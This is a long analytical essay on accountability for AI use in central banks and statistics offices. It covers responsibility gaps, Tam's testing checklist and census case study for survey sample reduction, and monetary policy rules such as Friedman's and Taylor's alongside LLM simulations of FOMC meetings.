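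A language model can also answer follow-up questions, often more fluently than an official, but its explanation is newly generated text that may not describe the process that produced the original output. People also invent reasons after the event, so this difference is smaller than it appears. A stronger reason to keep decisions with named people is that members of the rate-setting committee risk their reputation and reappointment if they cannot defend their record. Members of Parliament can compare what Taylor told them in February with Taylor's later votes and with the written account in Taylor's *Report to the Treasury Select Committee* (2026).

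People can defend their reasons only if they know where the evidence came from. At the hearing, both Greene and Pill relied on what firms tell the Bank's regional agents about pay. Pill has since said that the Bank uses AI models to extract numerical signals from the agents' conversations, according to *Huw Pill warns economy is getting tougher to predict* (2026), a press release from Moneyfacts, which supplies the Bank with data. A committee member who cites such a signal should be able to say how reliable it is. Mustacchi proposes that whenever AI plays a material part in an analysis, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they found, whether anyone questioned or overrode it, and who took responsibility for using it.

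This argument requires less in official statistics. The office owes the public a defence of the method and its error rates, which a senior statistician can give. Nobody needs an explanation of why the software coded their occupation as plumber, since the code has no effect on them.

### Judgement when the past is a poor guide

Models learn from past data, so they are reliable only while the relationships in those data hold. A pandemic or a sudden rise in energy prices can change those relationships, a shift economists call a structural break. Policy errors do the most harm at such times. According to the argument from judgement, people should therefore make the decision, because they can reason about a situation that has no precedent.

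*On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (2023) turns similar concerns into criteria for using AI in financial policy. The criteria include whether there are enough data to learn from, whether the authorities rewrite the rules in response to events, whether they can state a clear objective and whether a mistake would be small or catastrophic. By most of these criteria, coding survey answers is well suited to AI, because the office has many examples, a fixed classification and time to correct mistakes. Setting interest rates in a crisis is poorly suited, although the inflation target is unusually clear for a public policy.

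Economists estimate the Bank of England's central forecasting model from historical data, so it depends on the past, as AI models do. Central banks already depart from their standard models when they distrust them. Taylor (2026) noted in *Central reservations* that the Bank's April 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* contained no central forecast, only scenarios that rested on non-standard judgements. Benford said that the Bank's central model has 175 parameters, compared with more than 405 billion in the largest AI models. People can examine the smaller model's assumptions more easily, which helps when they need to decide what to discard.

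The argument's weak premise is that people judge structural breaks well. Pill gave the Treasury Committee an example. In the summer of 2024, when the Bank was starting to cut interest rates, its agents expected pay settlements in 2025 of between 2% and 4%. By the autumn they expected the upper half of that range, a survey in early 2025 put the figure at 3.7%, and the outcome was 3.9%. Inflationary pressure eased more slowly than the Monetary Policy Committee had anticipated. The agents had gathered their intelligence directly from businesses, yet it was too optimistic for more than a year. One episode cannot show whether a model would have done better, but it shows that keeping people in charge does not guarantee good judgement after a shock.

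This argument for human decisions depends more than the others on how capable the software is. If AI systems came to forecast better than economists during structural breaks, Nabiullina's "so far" would no longer hold, but the arguments from delegation and reasons would be largely unaffected.

### Trust, and the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer

Official figures and monetary policy work better when people trust them. Some argue that people will trust an institution only if an identifiable person answers for its work, and that each figure and decision therefore needs such a person.

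The central bankers offer no evidence on whether trust depends on such a person. Bullock called public access to the bank's documented reasons "a cornerstone of trust in the RBA", which concerns records more than people. Waller said that adopting AI responsibly could strengthen public trust but gave no data. People might trust a statistics office because its past figures have held up, or because independent researchers can reproduce them. An answerable head probably matters most after a mistake, when the public wants to know that someone is responsible for correcting it.

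A named person is also an easy target, as a case that did not involve AI shows. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. The bureau routinely revises its estimates as late survey replies arrive and it recalculates the seasonal adjustment. President Trump said without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

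Congress could reasonably have asked McEntarfer why the early estimates were revised so much, whether falling response rates had made them less reliable and what the bureau was doing about it. A commissioner who had ignored a known fault might deserve to lose the job. But she was dismissed without a hearing or any finding that the methods were at fault. Bovens's definition of accountability includes a chance to explain and justify one's conduct, and McEntarfer faced the consequence without that chance.

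One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the official would have kept the job if the same methods had produced a welcome figure. If so, the official was dismissed because of the figure. Such a dismissal gives future commissioners a reason to delay or soften bad news and makes the public more likely to doubt favorable figures. The argument from trust therefore also requires that the answerable person be safe from removal over results that sound methods produced. McEntarfer's four-year term did not provide that protection.

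The case involved no AI, but it matters to offices that use AI. An office that could not explain its autocoder would struggle to rebut an accusation that it had rigged its figures. Test results recorded before the figures were known would help, because they would show that nobody could have chosen the method to suit the outcome.

### Blame without control

A person can be formally accountable for a decision while having had little control over what the software did. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that people can justly be held responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could control what happened. With an ordinary machine, the maker answers for defects and the operator for how they use it. This division fails when a machine keeps learning while in use, because neither can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagined a learning lift that strands an executive for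 half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The programmer used a sound method and the lift adapted to traffic in the building, so nobody can fairly be blamed.

Matthias did not think a human checker would solve the problem. One of the paper's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. If a specialist were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the software. Similarly, if clerks recoded all 50,000 records in a survey, a statistics office would have no reason to use an autocoder.

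Matthias also did not accept good average performance as an answer. He argued that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best, the machine can still make errors. This argument is persuasive for a single interest-rate decision, but less so for official statistics, where the aggregate is the product and staff can estimate its error before publication. Staff can also freeze the model before using it, which removes the continuous learning that much of Matthias's case depends on. If a vendor updated the model without notice, some of the unpredictability would return.

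Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that Matthias addressed only culpability, meaning whether someone deserves blame. They treat public bodies' duty to explain themselves as a separate kind of responsibility. This duty can apply even when nobody is to blame, so a chief statistician may owe Parliament an explanation and a correction for an error that no one could have foreseen. But AI can weaken this duty by moving discretion from officials to technical experts, often at private companies, whose work is harder for the public to scrutinise.

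Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies created gaps in responsibility long before machine learning. Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government decision in many different ways, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. Interviewers, coders, programmers and analysts already contribute to an unemployment rate. AI adds the model's developers, its vendor and whoever wrote its instructions.

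When something goes wrong, people often blame whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. A leader who "takes responsibility" often suffers little, and the gesture can end the search for what went wrong (Thompson, *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, 2014). Blaming only the organisation treats all its members alike, however much or little they did. In August 2026, Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India, told commercial banks that they could never excuse a decision by saying that the model had made it (ETV Bharat, *RBI Guv Asks Banks To Build Meaningful Human Oversight*, 2026). He placed the ultimate responsibility on the bank, which rules out blaming the software or its vendor but does not identify anyone inside the bank.

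Thompson's remedy is to appoint particular people in advance, with enough independence and information to monitor how the organisation works and to correct any weaknesses they find or recommend changes. If they neglect that duty, others will know whom to blame, even when the failure had many causes. Thompson also limits ignorance as an excuse. Executives can be responsible for a particular subordinate's mistake they did not foresee if it is of a kind so common that any competent official should guard against it. By now, drift in an autocoder and invented references in a language model's text are faults of that kind.

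Naming someone in advance also risks leaving that person to take the blame for a system's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator nearest to an automated system to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the operator can absorb the blame when the system fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at high altitude, suddenly had to take over. Public attention focused more on their mistakes than on the automation that had left them unprepared.

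A junior statistician could be in much the same position if an office asked them to approve thousands of machine-coded records in an afternoon. Their signature would give the office someone to blame without making the figures any safer. Supporters of named responsibility can accept Elish's argument against naming people who lack control and still want someone named, but the institution must then show that the person had real control.

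### Making a decision, or being able to change it

Real control might mean that the answerable person made the decision, or only that they had the power and information to change it. The second standard is closer to how large organisations work. The UK's National Statistician does not code survey answers or write the programs that process them. If people answered only for what they personally decided, no head of a statistics office would be accountable for such work. Thompson's overseers also monitor decisions they do not make themselves.

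For interest rates, the arguments about delegation and giving reasons support the stricter standard. The law gives the choice to the members of the rate-setting committee, and in the UK each member has to explain their own vote. A member who had adopted a model's recommended rate could explain only why they trusted the model. The Treasury Committee would learn little about how that member weighed jobs against inflation, the part of the decision that involves discretion. Members can still use AI forecasts as evidence, as they use staff forecasts, as long as they have their own reasons for the vote.

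The power to change the result should be enough for an unemployment rate, since the office owes the public a sound method rather than a personal verdict. Mustacchi requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand, question and reject its output. In a statistics office, the senior statistician would need to see error rates and a sample of difficult cases before release, and would need the authority to delay publication and another method to fall back on. A statistician who receives the finished table an hour before release and has no alternative can do little except sign it.

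People who have the power to reject an output may not notice when they should, and experiments on reviewers provide separate evidence on this. But if an office gives its statistician neither the time nor the means to intervene, it is fair to direct questions about an error to the manager who put the system into use on those terms, rather than to the statistician.

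## The case for trusting tests more than human involvement

Reviewers who read an output carefully may still be unable to tell that it is wrong. A clerk checking the autocoder described earlier would agree with about 97 of every 100 codes and could not tell from them that the occupation's total was too high, but a test against known answers would reveal the error.

In *Verify Before You Trust* (August 2026), the Australian statistical consultant Siu-Ming Tam argues that debates about responsible AI focus too much on who wrote the code and how closely people supervised each step. In Tam's view, those things matter but do not make a method safe. An office needs independent evidence that the method does what its developers claim, and evidence that nobody exposed respondents' data to needless risk while building and testing it.

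The argument covers statistical methods that an office develops with AI, up to their adoption. Tam leaves fairness between groups and monitoring after adoption to broader frameworks, such as the UN Economic Commission for Europe's framework on responsible AI.

On this view, AI could make official figures safer even as people write less of the code. In a 2014 methods roadmap for the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS), Tam reported that the bureau seldom used statistical models to collect and process data. Staff worried that a model's assumptions might be wrong, and testing them well enough to find out took a lot of work. Most of that work is programming, which an AI assistant can now do quickly.

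Such testing has two parts. Verification checks that a method has its stated properties and that the program implements it correctly. Validation checks that the method is fit for its actual use. An error-free program that assumes every state's labour market follows the same pattern would pass verification but could fail validation.

### Three roles and the problem of shared mistakes

Tam divides the work between a methodologist, an AI assistant and an auditor. The methodologist develops the method, sets the precision it must reach and chooses the conditions for testing it. Tam says choosing those conditions is a professional judgement that nobody can delegate. The assistant writes the code, generates artificial populations and runs the tests. Before anything goes into production, the auditor checks it against something the assistant did not produce, such as a published benchmark, past survey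 data or a calculation by hand. Tam thinks teams skip the auditor's role more often than the others.

The auditor is there to prevent correlated error. Suppose an assistant wrongly counts people who have not looked for work as unemployed. If it builds that mistake into both the estimation program and the artificial population used to test the program, the estimates will match the population's supposed true values and the program will pass.

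Researchers have measured this effect in ordinary software. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a language model writes tests after seeing faulty code, the tests often repeat the faults. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), such tests caught about 14% of faults, compared with 25% for tests written independently.

People make shared mistakes too. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separately written versions of the same program failed together more often than chance would explain. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this partly to programmers reading an ambiguous specification the same way. Two programs can therefore agree because both follow the same bad instruction.

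Tam describes code review by a fresh session of the same class of AI assistant as only weakly independent, even though the new session does not see how the first one reasoned. A model from a different provider, a human reviewer who took no part in the development, or a separately programmed benchmark would each provide stronger independence.

Changing provider may help less than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the third expected from random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies and designs, so better models may not solve the problem. In an exploratory check, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that some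 GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

Multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to code review, where there are many more ways to be wrong. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found a 52.2% overlap between the findings of reviews by the same AI model, so a second review can evidently find something new even at the weakest level of independence. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that AI reviewers also frequently judge correct code to be faulty, which means somebody has to decide which complaints are right.

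### The checklist and the protection of data

Tam turns the argument into seven instructions for an office that is considering a new method:

1. State the property the method must have, and the pass mark, before testing.
2. Test against a known truth, artificial or real, often enough that luck cannot explain the result.
3. If the method falls short, improve it and test again. Disclose any gap that remains instead of dropping the difficult cases.
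4. Apply the same scrutiny to the testing software.
5. Test at the sample size the office will actually use.
6. Prefer artificial or aggregate data to real individual records.
7. Keep a dated record of each test and its result.

Tam's own project showed the value of the fourth instruction. An early version of the testing program contained an invented design effect, a measure of how much a survey's structure adds to its sampling error. It also treated a partly artificial variable as real data. Both errors would have distorted the assessment of a method that had not caused them, and Tam removed them before drawing any conclusions.

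The data-protection half of the argument is that if the test population is artificial, the assistant can work on it freely because no respondent is at risk. Using real records is an exception that requires a separate agreement. Offices often judge requests for real records with the Five Safes, a framework that asks whether the project is appropriate, the people are trustworthy, the setting is secure, the data are hard to link to individuals and the results reveal nothing confidential.

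A commercial AI assistant mainly makes it harder to meet the requirement for a secure setting, because records may leave the office. One way to avoid this is to have the assistant write the program using artificial data, and then have staff run it on the real records inside the office's own system.

### A search for the smallest adequate sample

Tam applied the checklist to a method for cutting survey costs. The method searches for the smallest sample that still gives precise enough figures for every variable, nationally and in each region. Tam measures precision by the relative standard error, the typical sampling error as a percentage of the estimate. If a region's unemployment rate is 4% and its relative standard error is 8%, the typical error is about 0.3 percentage points.

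The first stage uses an established technique, Bethel allocation, to find the cheapest sample that meets all the targets at once. The second stage asks whether a statistical model can make do with fewer people. The model, known as hierarchical Bayes, predicts each area's result from its characteristics and from the pattern across all areas. For an average such as hours worked, it then combines that prediction with the answers from the area itself:

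estimate = B × the area's own result + (1 − B) × the model's prediction,

where B = σ² / (σ² + ψ). Here σ² measures how much areas truly differ from their predictions, and ψ measures the sampling error in the area's own result. A smaller sample raises ψ and lowers B, so the estimate relies more on the prediction. A similar calculation applies to unemployment. The procedure tries progressively smaller samples and keeps the smallest one that passes every check.

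In *More with Less*, Tam (2026) tested the method on an artificial population of one million people in ten regions. The targets were a relative standard error of at most 3% nationally and 8% in each region. Bethel allocation needed 91,308 people and the model needed 18,262, a reduction of 80%. The model did not meet all the targets at first, and Tam had to try many settings before it did.

To check that the result was not luck, Tam drew 1,000 samples from the population and fitted the model to each. A 95% interval should contain the true value in about 95% of samples, a property called coverage. Coverage was 93.0% for employment and 97.7% for unemployment. An 85% cut was acceptable in four further artificial populations, but a 90% cut missed the regional target in all four.

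The method also produced regional intervals that contained the true value too rarely when regions differed unusually little. Two attempted repairs failed, and Tam reported the problem as a limitation.

### The failure in New South Wales

Artificial populations follow rules that their designer chose, so Tam next used real records from the 2021 Australian census. The ABS had released them as a 5% sample with protections against identifying people. Tam treated this sample as a complete population, so the true values were known. At first the method could not reduce the sample. After Tam relaxed the regional target, the method cut the sample by 90%, from 42,018 people to 4,203, and the national estimates were still within 1% of the true values.

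Tam then drew 50 samples and checked the coverage in each of Australia's eight states and territories. In New South Wales, the most populous, the 95% interval for employment contained the true value in only 70% of samples. Coverage was also below 90% in Victoria, Queensland and the Northern Territory.

The model's stated uncertainty roughly matched the actual spread of the estimates, which ruled out the possibility that the intervals were too narrow. New South Wales's own respondents counted for about 20 to 25% of its estimate. That share was much the same in Western Australia, where the method worked well, so heavier reliance on the model's prediction was not the explanation either.

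The error came from the model's prediction, which assumed a single national pattern. The predicted employment rate was off by no more than half a percentage point in Western Australia, but by almost two points in New South Wales. Since the prediction made up at least three quarters of the estimate, the New South Wales estimate was off by about 1.5 points. The intervals had a reasonable width but were centred on the wrong values.

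This failure is evidence against the claim in *More with Less* that a reduction "is real" if the model passes the precision check. The model passed that check on the census data, but its intervals missed the true value for the largest state in 30% of samples. The check uses the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, so a model can be precise about a state and still be wrong. In the artificial populations, with 85% of the sample removed, about 95% of that estimated uncertainty came from the model and only 5% from an area's respondents.

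Tam fixed the model by giving each state its own baseline level of employment. On the same 50 samples, coverage rose to 98% in New South Wales and was between 92% and 98% in all eight regions. But Tam had used those samples to find the fault, so they could not fairly test the fix. Tam then drew 50 new samples and analysed them with a second program, written in Python instead of R. Coverage was 86% (43 of 50 samples) in both New South Wales and the Northern Territory, and between 92% and 100% in the other six regions.

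Tam regards the 86% as consistent with the 95% target, citing a margin of error from 73% to 94%, but that range excludes 95%. A result of 43 or fewer out of 50 would occur only about 1.2% of the time if true coverage were 95%, and about 23% of the time if it were 90%. The repair probably helped a good deal but may well have left some of the problem.

The samples and the program changed together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the fall from 98% to 86%. The new samples also came from the same 2021 records, so they test the repaired model on a different draw of people but not on a labour market that has changed since. Because the repaired model borrows less from other states, an office would need to repeat the search to find out whether a 90% cut still meets the targets.

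### A pass mark that changed after the test

The 90% reduction depends on a target that Tam changed after seeing a result, although the first item on the checklist is to fix the target beforehand. When the census test allowed no reduction, Tam raised the permitted relative standard error for each state from 8% to 25%.

Tam justifies replacing the 8% target on the grounds that nobody had ever compared it with an outside standard. The ABS publishes a 25% cut-off for state labour force estimates, so Tam adopted that figure. Using a recognised standard is better than inventing one, and a mistaken target is worth correcting. Tam also disclosed the change, so readers can judge it for themselves.

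But the ABS uses the 25% cut-off to warn readers about small cells in detailed tables. The ABS's *Standard error models for the Labour Force Survey* (2005) explains that it puts an asterisk beside any estimate with sampling error at or above that level and advises readers to use the estimate with caution. In New South Wales the cut-off applied to estimates of about 6,010 unemployed people or fewer, a tiny part of the state's total. The ABS (2020) described sampling error at that level as "too high for most practical purposes".

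The bureau plans its sample around separate accuracy targets for employment and unemployment in each state, according to the ABS's *Labour Force Survey Sample Design, May 2013* (2013). Those targets would have suited Tam's purpose better. If a state's unemployment rate is 4%, a relative standard error of 25% gives a 95% interval from about 2% to 6%. A relative standard error of 8% gives an interval from about 3.4% to 4.6%. A government could not tell a strong labour market from a weak one with the wider interval.

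The census result therefore shows that a much smaller sample could keep the error in state figures below the level at which the ABS warns readers. It does not show that 4,203 people could replace the roughly 50,000 in the current survey (ABS, *Labour Force, Australia methodology*, 2026) with no loss of accuracy. The bureau has tried a far smaller cut, reducing the sample by 24% in July 2008 and restoring it in December 2009.

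A second threshold is in doubt. *More with Less* sets the largest acceptable error in any region at 25%, whereas *Verify Before You Trust* gives 45% for unemployment and describes it as fixed in advance. In one sample from the artificial population, the worst regional unemployment estimate was off by 43%, which exceeds the first limit but not the second. That sample was unusually bad, since the worst error averaged 18.4% over 1,000 samples. A smaller discrepancy is that Tam's *Post-Hoc Inference of Cross-Classified Statistics from Hierarchical Bayes Survey Weights* (2026) attributes the same coverage figures to 5,000 samples. The dated record that the checklist requires should settle both points.

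*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for checking AI-produced research. Each analysis runs in two separately built statistical systems, and all the code is written and frozen before either produces a result. Default rules settle any details the researcher left open, such as the significance level, so nobody can choose them to suit the answer. An office could likewise fix its pass marks in advance by lodging them with a colleague who has no stake in the method. If a pass mark later proved mistaken, the office could change it and then test the method on data it had not yet used.

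### An auditor from the same family

Tam had a second AI session review the code against the written method. Both sessions used the same class of assistant, so the review was only weakly independent. Tam concedes that a fully independent audit would need more, and calls the auditor's role "aspirational" in a study with one author.

The second program was in a different language, but it was not fully independent of the first, because Tam prepared both with Anthropic's Claude and both followed the same written method. Comparing them could expose a slip in one version, but a misunderstanding in the method would probably have appeared in both, as in the Knight and Leveson experiment.

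Other parts of the project had better outside checks. Tam assembled the programs from published statistical packages that their developers had tested for other purposes, including one from Statistics Netherlands and another from Italy's statistics office. The census records were also independent, and they supported Tam's main claim by exposing the fault in New South Wales. An AI reviewer comparing the code with the written method could easily have missed that fault, because the code did what the method required.

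### How much human judgement remains

A person made the choices that mattered most in this project. Tam set the first targets and refused to accept the result that no reduction was possible. Tam then picked the 25% standard, decided which explanations for New South Wales to investigate, and judged that 86% was good enough. An independent auditor might have disagreed with both the standard and the judgment about 86%.

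AI cut each diagnostic step from days to minutes, which helped Tam trace the problem to its source. That speed also makes it easier to keep adjusting a method until some version passes. Tam tried different model settings, two repairs for the regional coverage problem, a new target and a new baseline for each state. There were good reasons for each change, but the more changes a developer can try, the more it matters that the final test uses fresh data and a pass mark that someone else controls.

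Software could take over some of this judgement. An AI agent could probably have run the same sequence of diagnoses. At present, though, *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) finds that human involvement "remains essential" for analysing AI-written tests and confirming that they expect the right results. Setting the pass mark is harder to delegate, because how much error is acceptable in a state's unemployment rate depends on what people use the rate for and who loses if it is wrong, which a simulation cannot determine.

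Trusting tests therefore changes people's work more than it replaces them. They spend less time reading output and more time setting standards and deciding what a failed test means. Allorant and Smith (2026), in *Algorithm-assisted inference and the future of official statistics*, conclude that such methods can succeed only if offices can make them auditable, reproducible and publicly defensible. Good tests and records do much to make methods auditable and reproducible, but an official still has to explain to a parliamentary committee why a 25% margin was acceptable.

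The approach works best where an office can know the true answer and test against it many times. Survey methods and autocoders meet that condition, at least until the population or the language changes, and Tam accepts that passing the checklist does not guarantee good performance after adoption. A central bank can also test a nowcasting model on new data, though it has to wait for the outcomes. Interest-rate decisions are much harder to test because the bank never sees what would have happened at a different rate. It can simulate the alternatives in an economic model, but the results are reliable only if the model is right.

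## The case for letting rules or AI make more policy decisions

Because interest-rate decisions are hard to test, a central bank can repeat a mistake for years before anyone can show that it was one. Some economists would therefore limit officials' discretion by tying monetary policy to a rule that the public knows in advance, and a few writers would now hand the decision to an AI system. Outsiders can predict and check a known procedure more easily than the judgement of whoever holds office.

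### Friedman's computer

The economist Milton Friedman long advised the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) to increase the money supply by a steady 3% a year, which would roughly match output growth and keep prices roughly stable. In *Monetary Policy Structures*, Friedman (1984) told members of Congress that a Fed with such a simple job would have no great prestige, and that "you might as well replace it with a computer."

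Friedman's remark was part of an argument about officials' motives. He had come to believe that officials pursue their own interests, as business owners do, and easily persuade themselves that a policy that would make them unimportant is bad for the country. He therefore thought that appointing better people would change little. By 1984 his ideal was to freeze the stock of banknotes and of banks' deposits at the Fed, and then abolish the Fed. He also thought it intolerable in a democracy that unelected people could cause a major inflation or recession. Those who want named officials to make each decision share that worry, but they would hold officials accountable for their choices, while Friedman wanted to remove the choices altogether.

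In one of his last interviews, quoted in Mankiw's *Mac or PC?* (2007), Friedman still favoured letting a computer run monetary policy, depending on its program. He accepted that a wise manager would sometimes do better than a fixed growth rate, but thought this would be rare.

A fixed growth rate for the money supply works only if a given amount of money supports a fairly steady amount of spending. At the 1984 session, Friedman estimated that new interest-bearing accounts had led people to want to hold about 11% more money. Even after allowing for this, he expected inflation of 6 to 8% by the end of the year, but it was about 4%. The error supports his doubts that anyone can fine-tune the economy, but it also counts against his rule, which cannot adjust when people change how much money they hold.

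### Why a free hand can produce worse results

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave a reason for rules that holds even if officials are public-spirited and well informed. A plan can be the best one when a central bank announces it but stop being the best once people have acted on it, which economists call time inconsistency.

Suppose that unemployment is 5% whenever inflation matches what people expected, and that each extra point of inflation lowers it by half a point for a while. The bank wants 2% inflation and low unemployment, and it scores each outcome by

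loss = (inflation − 2)² + 4 × unemployment,

where a lower number is better.

| Inflation people expect | Inflation the bank delivers | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 20 |
| 2% | 3% | 4.5% | 19 |
| 3% | 2% | 5.5% | 22 |
| 3% | 3% | 5% | 21 |

The bank promises 2% inflation, and firms and unions sign wage contracts on that basis. Once they have signed, the bank can reduce its loss from 20 to 19 by letting inflation rise to 3%. But firms and unions can work this out, so they expect 3% from the start. Delivering 2% would now raise unemployment to 5.5%, so the bank delivers 3% and its loss is 21. Unemployment is back at 5%, and inflation is a point higher than it needed to be.

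The bank made the best available choice at every step, so a cleverer official would not have helped. The bank would have done better if it had been unable to break its promise. A milder remedy is to give the decision to independent officials with a fixed inflation goal, which works as long as they do not want to push unemployment below 5%. Supporters of rules reply that such officials could still give in to pressure. By the same logic, a rule that officials can drop whenever they like would not help either.

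### The Taylor rule and its inputs

In 1993 John Taylor, a Stanford economist (not the Bank of England's Alan Taylor), proposed a rule that responds to the state of the economy:

interest rate = neutral real rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − target) + 0.5 × output gap.

The neutral real rate is the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds the level the economy can sustain. With inflation at 3%, a 2% target, a 2% neutral real rate and an output gap of 1%, the rule gives

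2 + 3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 6%.

If inflation rises by one percentage point, the rule raises the interest rate by one and a half points. Borrowing therefore becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, and spending slows.

If economists later revise the output gap to minus 1%, the last term becomes −0.5 and the rule gives 5%. The revised estimate lowers the recommended rate by a full percentage point, even though nobody used any discretion over the rate itself. Athanasios Orphanides's *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (2001) compared the Taylor rule's recommendations using the figures available at the time with those using revised figures, and found that they differed considerably. A rule therefore moves much of the judgement from setting the rate to measuring the inputs.

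Somebody also has to choose the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) lists a "balanced-approach" rule that gives twice as much weight to slack in the economy. In the example, it would give a rate of 6.5% before the revision and 4.5% after. Another rule uses neither the neutral rate nor the gap. It adjusts last quarter's interest rate for inflation and the change in unemployment over the past year. However, the Fed cites research suggesting that such rules often make employment and inflation more volatile.

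The July 2026 *Monetary Rules Report* from Fed Agenda, an online newsletter, found that leading rules prescribed interest rates from 3.76% to 6.01%, while the Fed's actual range was 3.5% to 3.75%. It is useful to know that all the rules prescribed a higher rate, but a committee that wanted to follow "the rule" could have justified anything from one quarter-point rise to nine.

AI might improve the data behind policy decisions. The Wall Street Journal's *How AI could improve economic policymaking* argues that AI will make central banks more accurate, because they now rely on late and provisional figures. Faster estimates would help less with the output gap, which nobody observes directly, so even old estimates of it remain open to dispute.

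### Proposals to make the Federal Reserve publish a rule

In November 2015 the US House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization (FORM) Act. According to the economics blog Econbrowser, it required the Fed to specify a "Directive Policy Rule" for its main interest rate. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, told congressional leaders in a letter that the bill would impose a mathematical formula and severely damage the economy (Federal Reserve, 2015). According to AFP's *Yellen warns proposed law on Fed would damage US economy*, she also argued that following such a formula over the previous six years would have made the economic crisis much worse, and that the bill would politicise monetary policy.

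John Taylor replied in *The Fed's Letter to Congress and the FORM Debate* (Economics One, 2015) that the bill did not require a formula. The Fed would choose its own strategy and could depart from it, as long as it explained why. The bill's wording left room for both readings. The *Statement on Policy Rules Legislation* (2016), by supporters of the bill, quotes the bill's requirement of a strategy or rule for the "systematic quantitative adjustment" of policy. A strategy that specifies how far the rate should move is close to a formula, even if the Fed can rewrite it.

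The bill never became law. Yellen's objection about politics was stronger than her objection to formulas, because having to justify each departure from the formula would give legislators a regular occasion to press for lower rates. But Congress already questions the Fed's chair twice a year, and a published benchmark might leave less room for general complaints at those hearings.

A newer, more modest proposal comes from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government. Its *Make the Fed's Report to Congress Worth Reading* recommends that Congress require the Fed to publish the results of at least two standard rules in every report and explain any departure from them. The Fed already publishes such a comparison voluntarily, though not in every report. In July 2026 it acknowledged that its rules prescribed a rate slightly above its target range, but gave no specific reason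 for the difference. Three committee members voted for a rise later that month, and in September the committee raised the range by a quarter of a point.

That rise does not prove the rules were right in July, since new data arrived in between. Still, an explanation in July would have let Congress compare the Fed's reasons with what followed. The Fed objects that simple rules omit much of what its policymakers consider and rely on uncertain estimates, so it is "undesirable, at present" to follow any one of them strictly. This is a good reason not to follow a rule automatically, but a weak one for not explaining a departure from it.

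The dispute now includes the economic effects of AI. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's current chair, has argued that productivity gains from AI would justify lower rates. The Cato Institute's *Marc Andreessen’s Comments Make the Case for a Rules-Based Fed* replies that credible estimates of those gains differ by roughly a factor of ten, and that the Fed should not base policy on one of them. A Taylor rule would not entirely avoid this problem. A productivity boom could change the neutral real rate, which is an input to the rule, so the Fed would still have to make much the same forecast.

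### Simulated rate-setting committees

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets US interest rates and has twelve voting members. Researchers have built simulations in which language models play those members. *MiniFed* (2024) was an early attempt. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy at predicting decisions in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. Predicting no change every time would have been right at nine of them.

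Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025) simulated the July 2025 FOMC meeting in *FOMC In Silico*. Their models produced a rate of 4.42%, inside the actual range of 4.25 to 4.5%. In a longer version of the paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) then tested the method on all 218 FOMC meetings from February 2000 to June 2026.

Each simulated member was a copy of GPT-4o with a real member's biography and policy leanings. It received the economic data available at the time. The members first discussed the economy without naming a rate and then stated the rates they favoured. The chair proposed a rate, and the members voted on it. If a majority dissented, the median of their preferred rates applied. Before every meeting, Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the real interest rate and gave it the real committee's previous statement.

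The table compares this with three simpler methods. The mechanical vote combines the same members' opinions by formula, without discussion. Errors are in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Method | Average error, all meetings | Average error when the Fed changed rates | Right direction when the Fed changed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated discussion | 8.3 | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Mechanical vote | 7.5 | 13.6 | 90.5% |
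| Forecast of no change | 12.6 | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 35.0 | 66.2% |

*Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), an ECB economist's comment, summarises the study's question as whether deliberation leads to different decisions from a rules-based vote. Deliberation made little difference to accuracy on average and mainly produced agreement. Leaving out the discussion of the economy or the chair's opening remarks raised dissent by about 40%. This casts some doubt on the value of adding debate to systems such as the one in *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025), which makes models debate because earlier methods overlooked deliberation.

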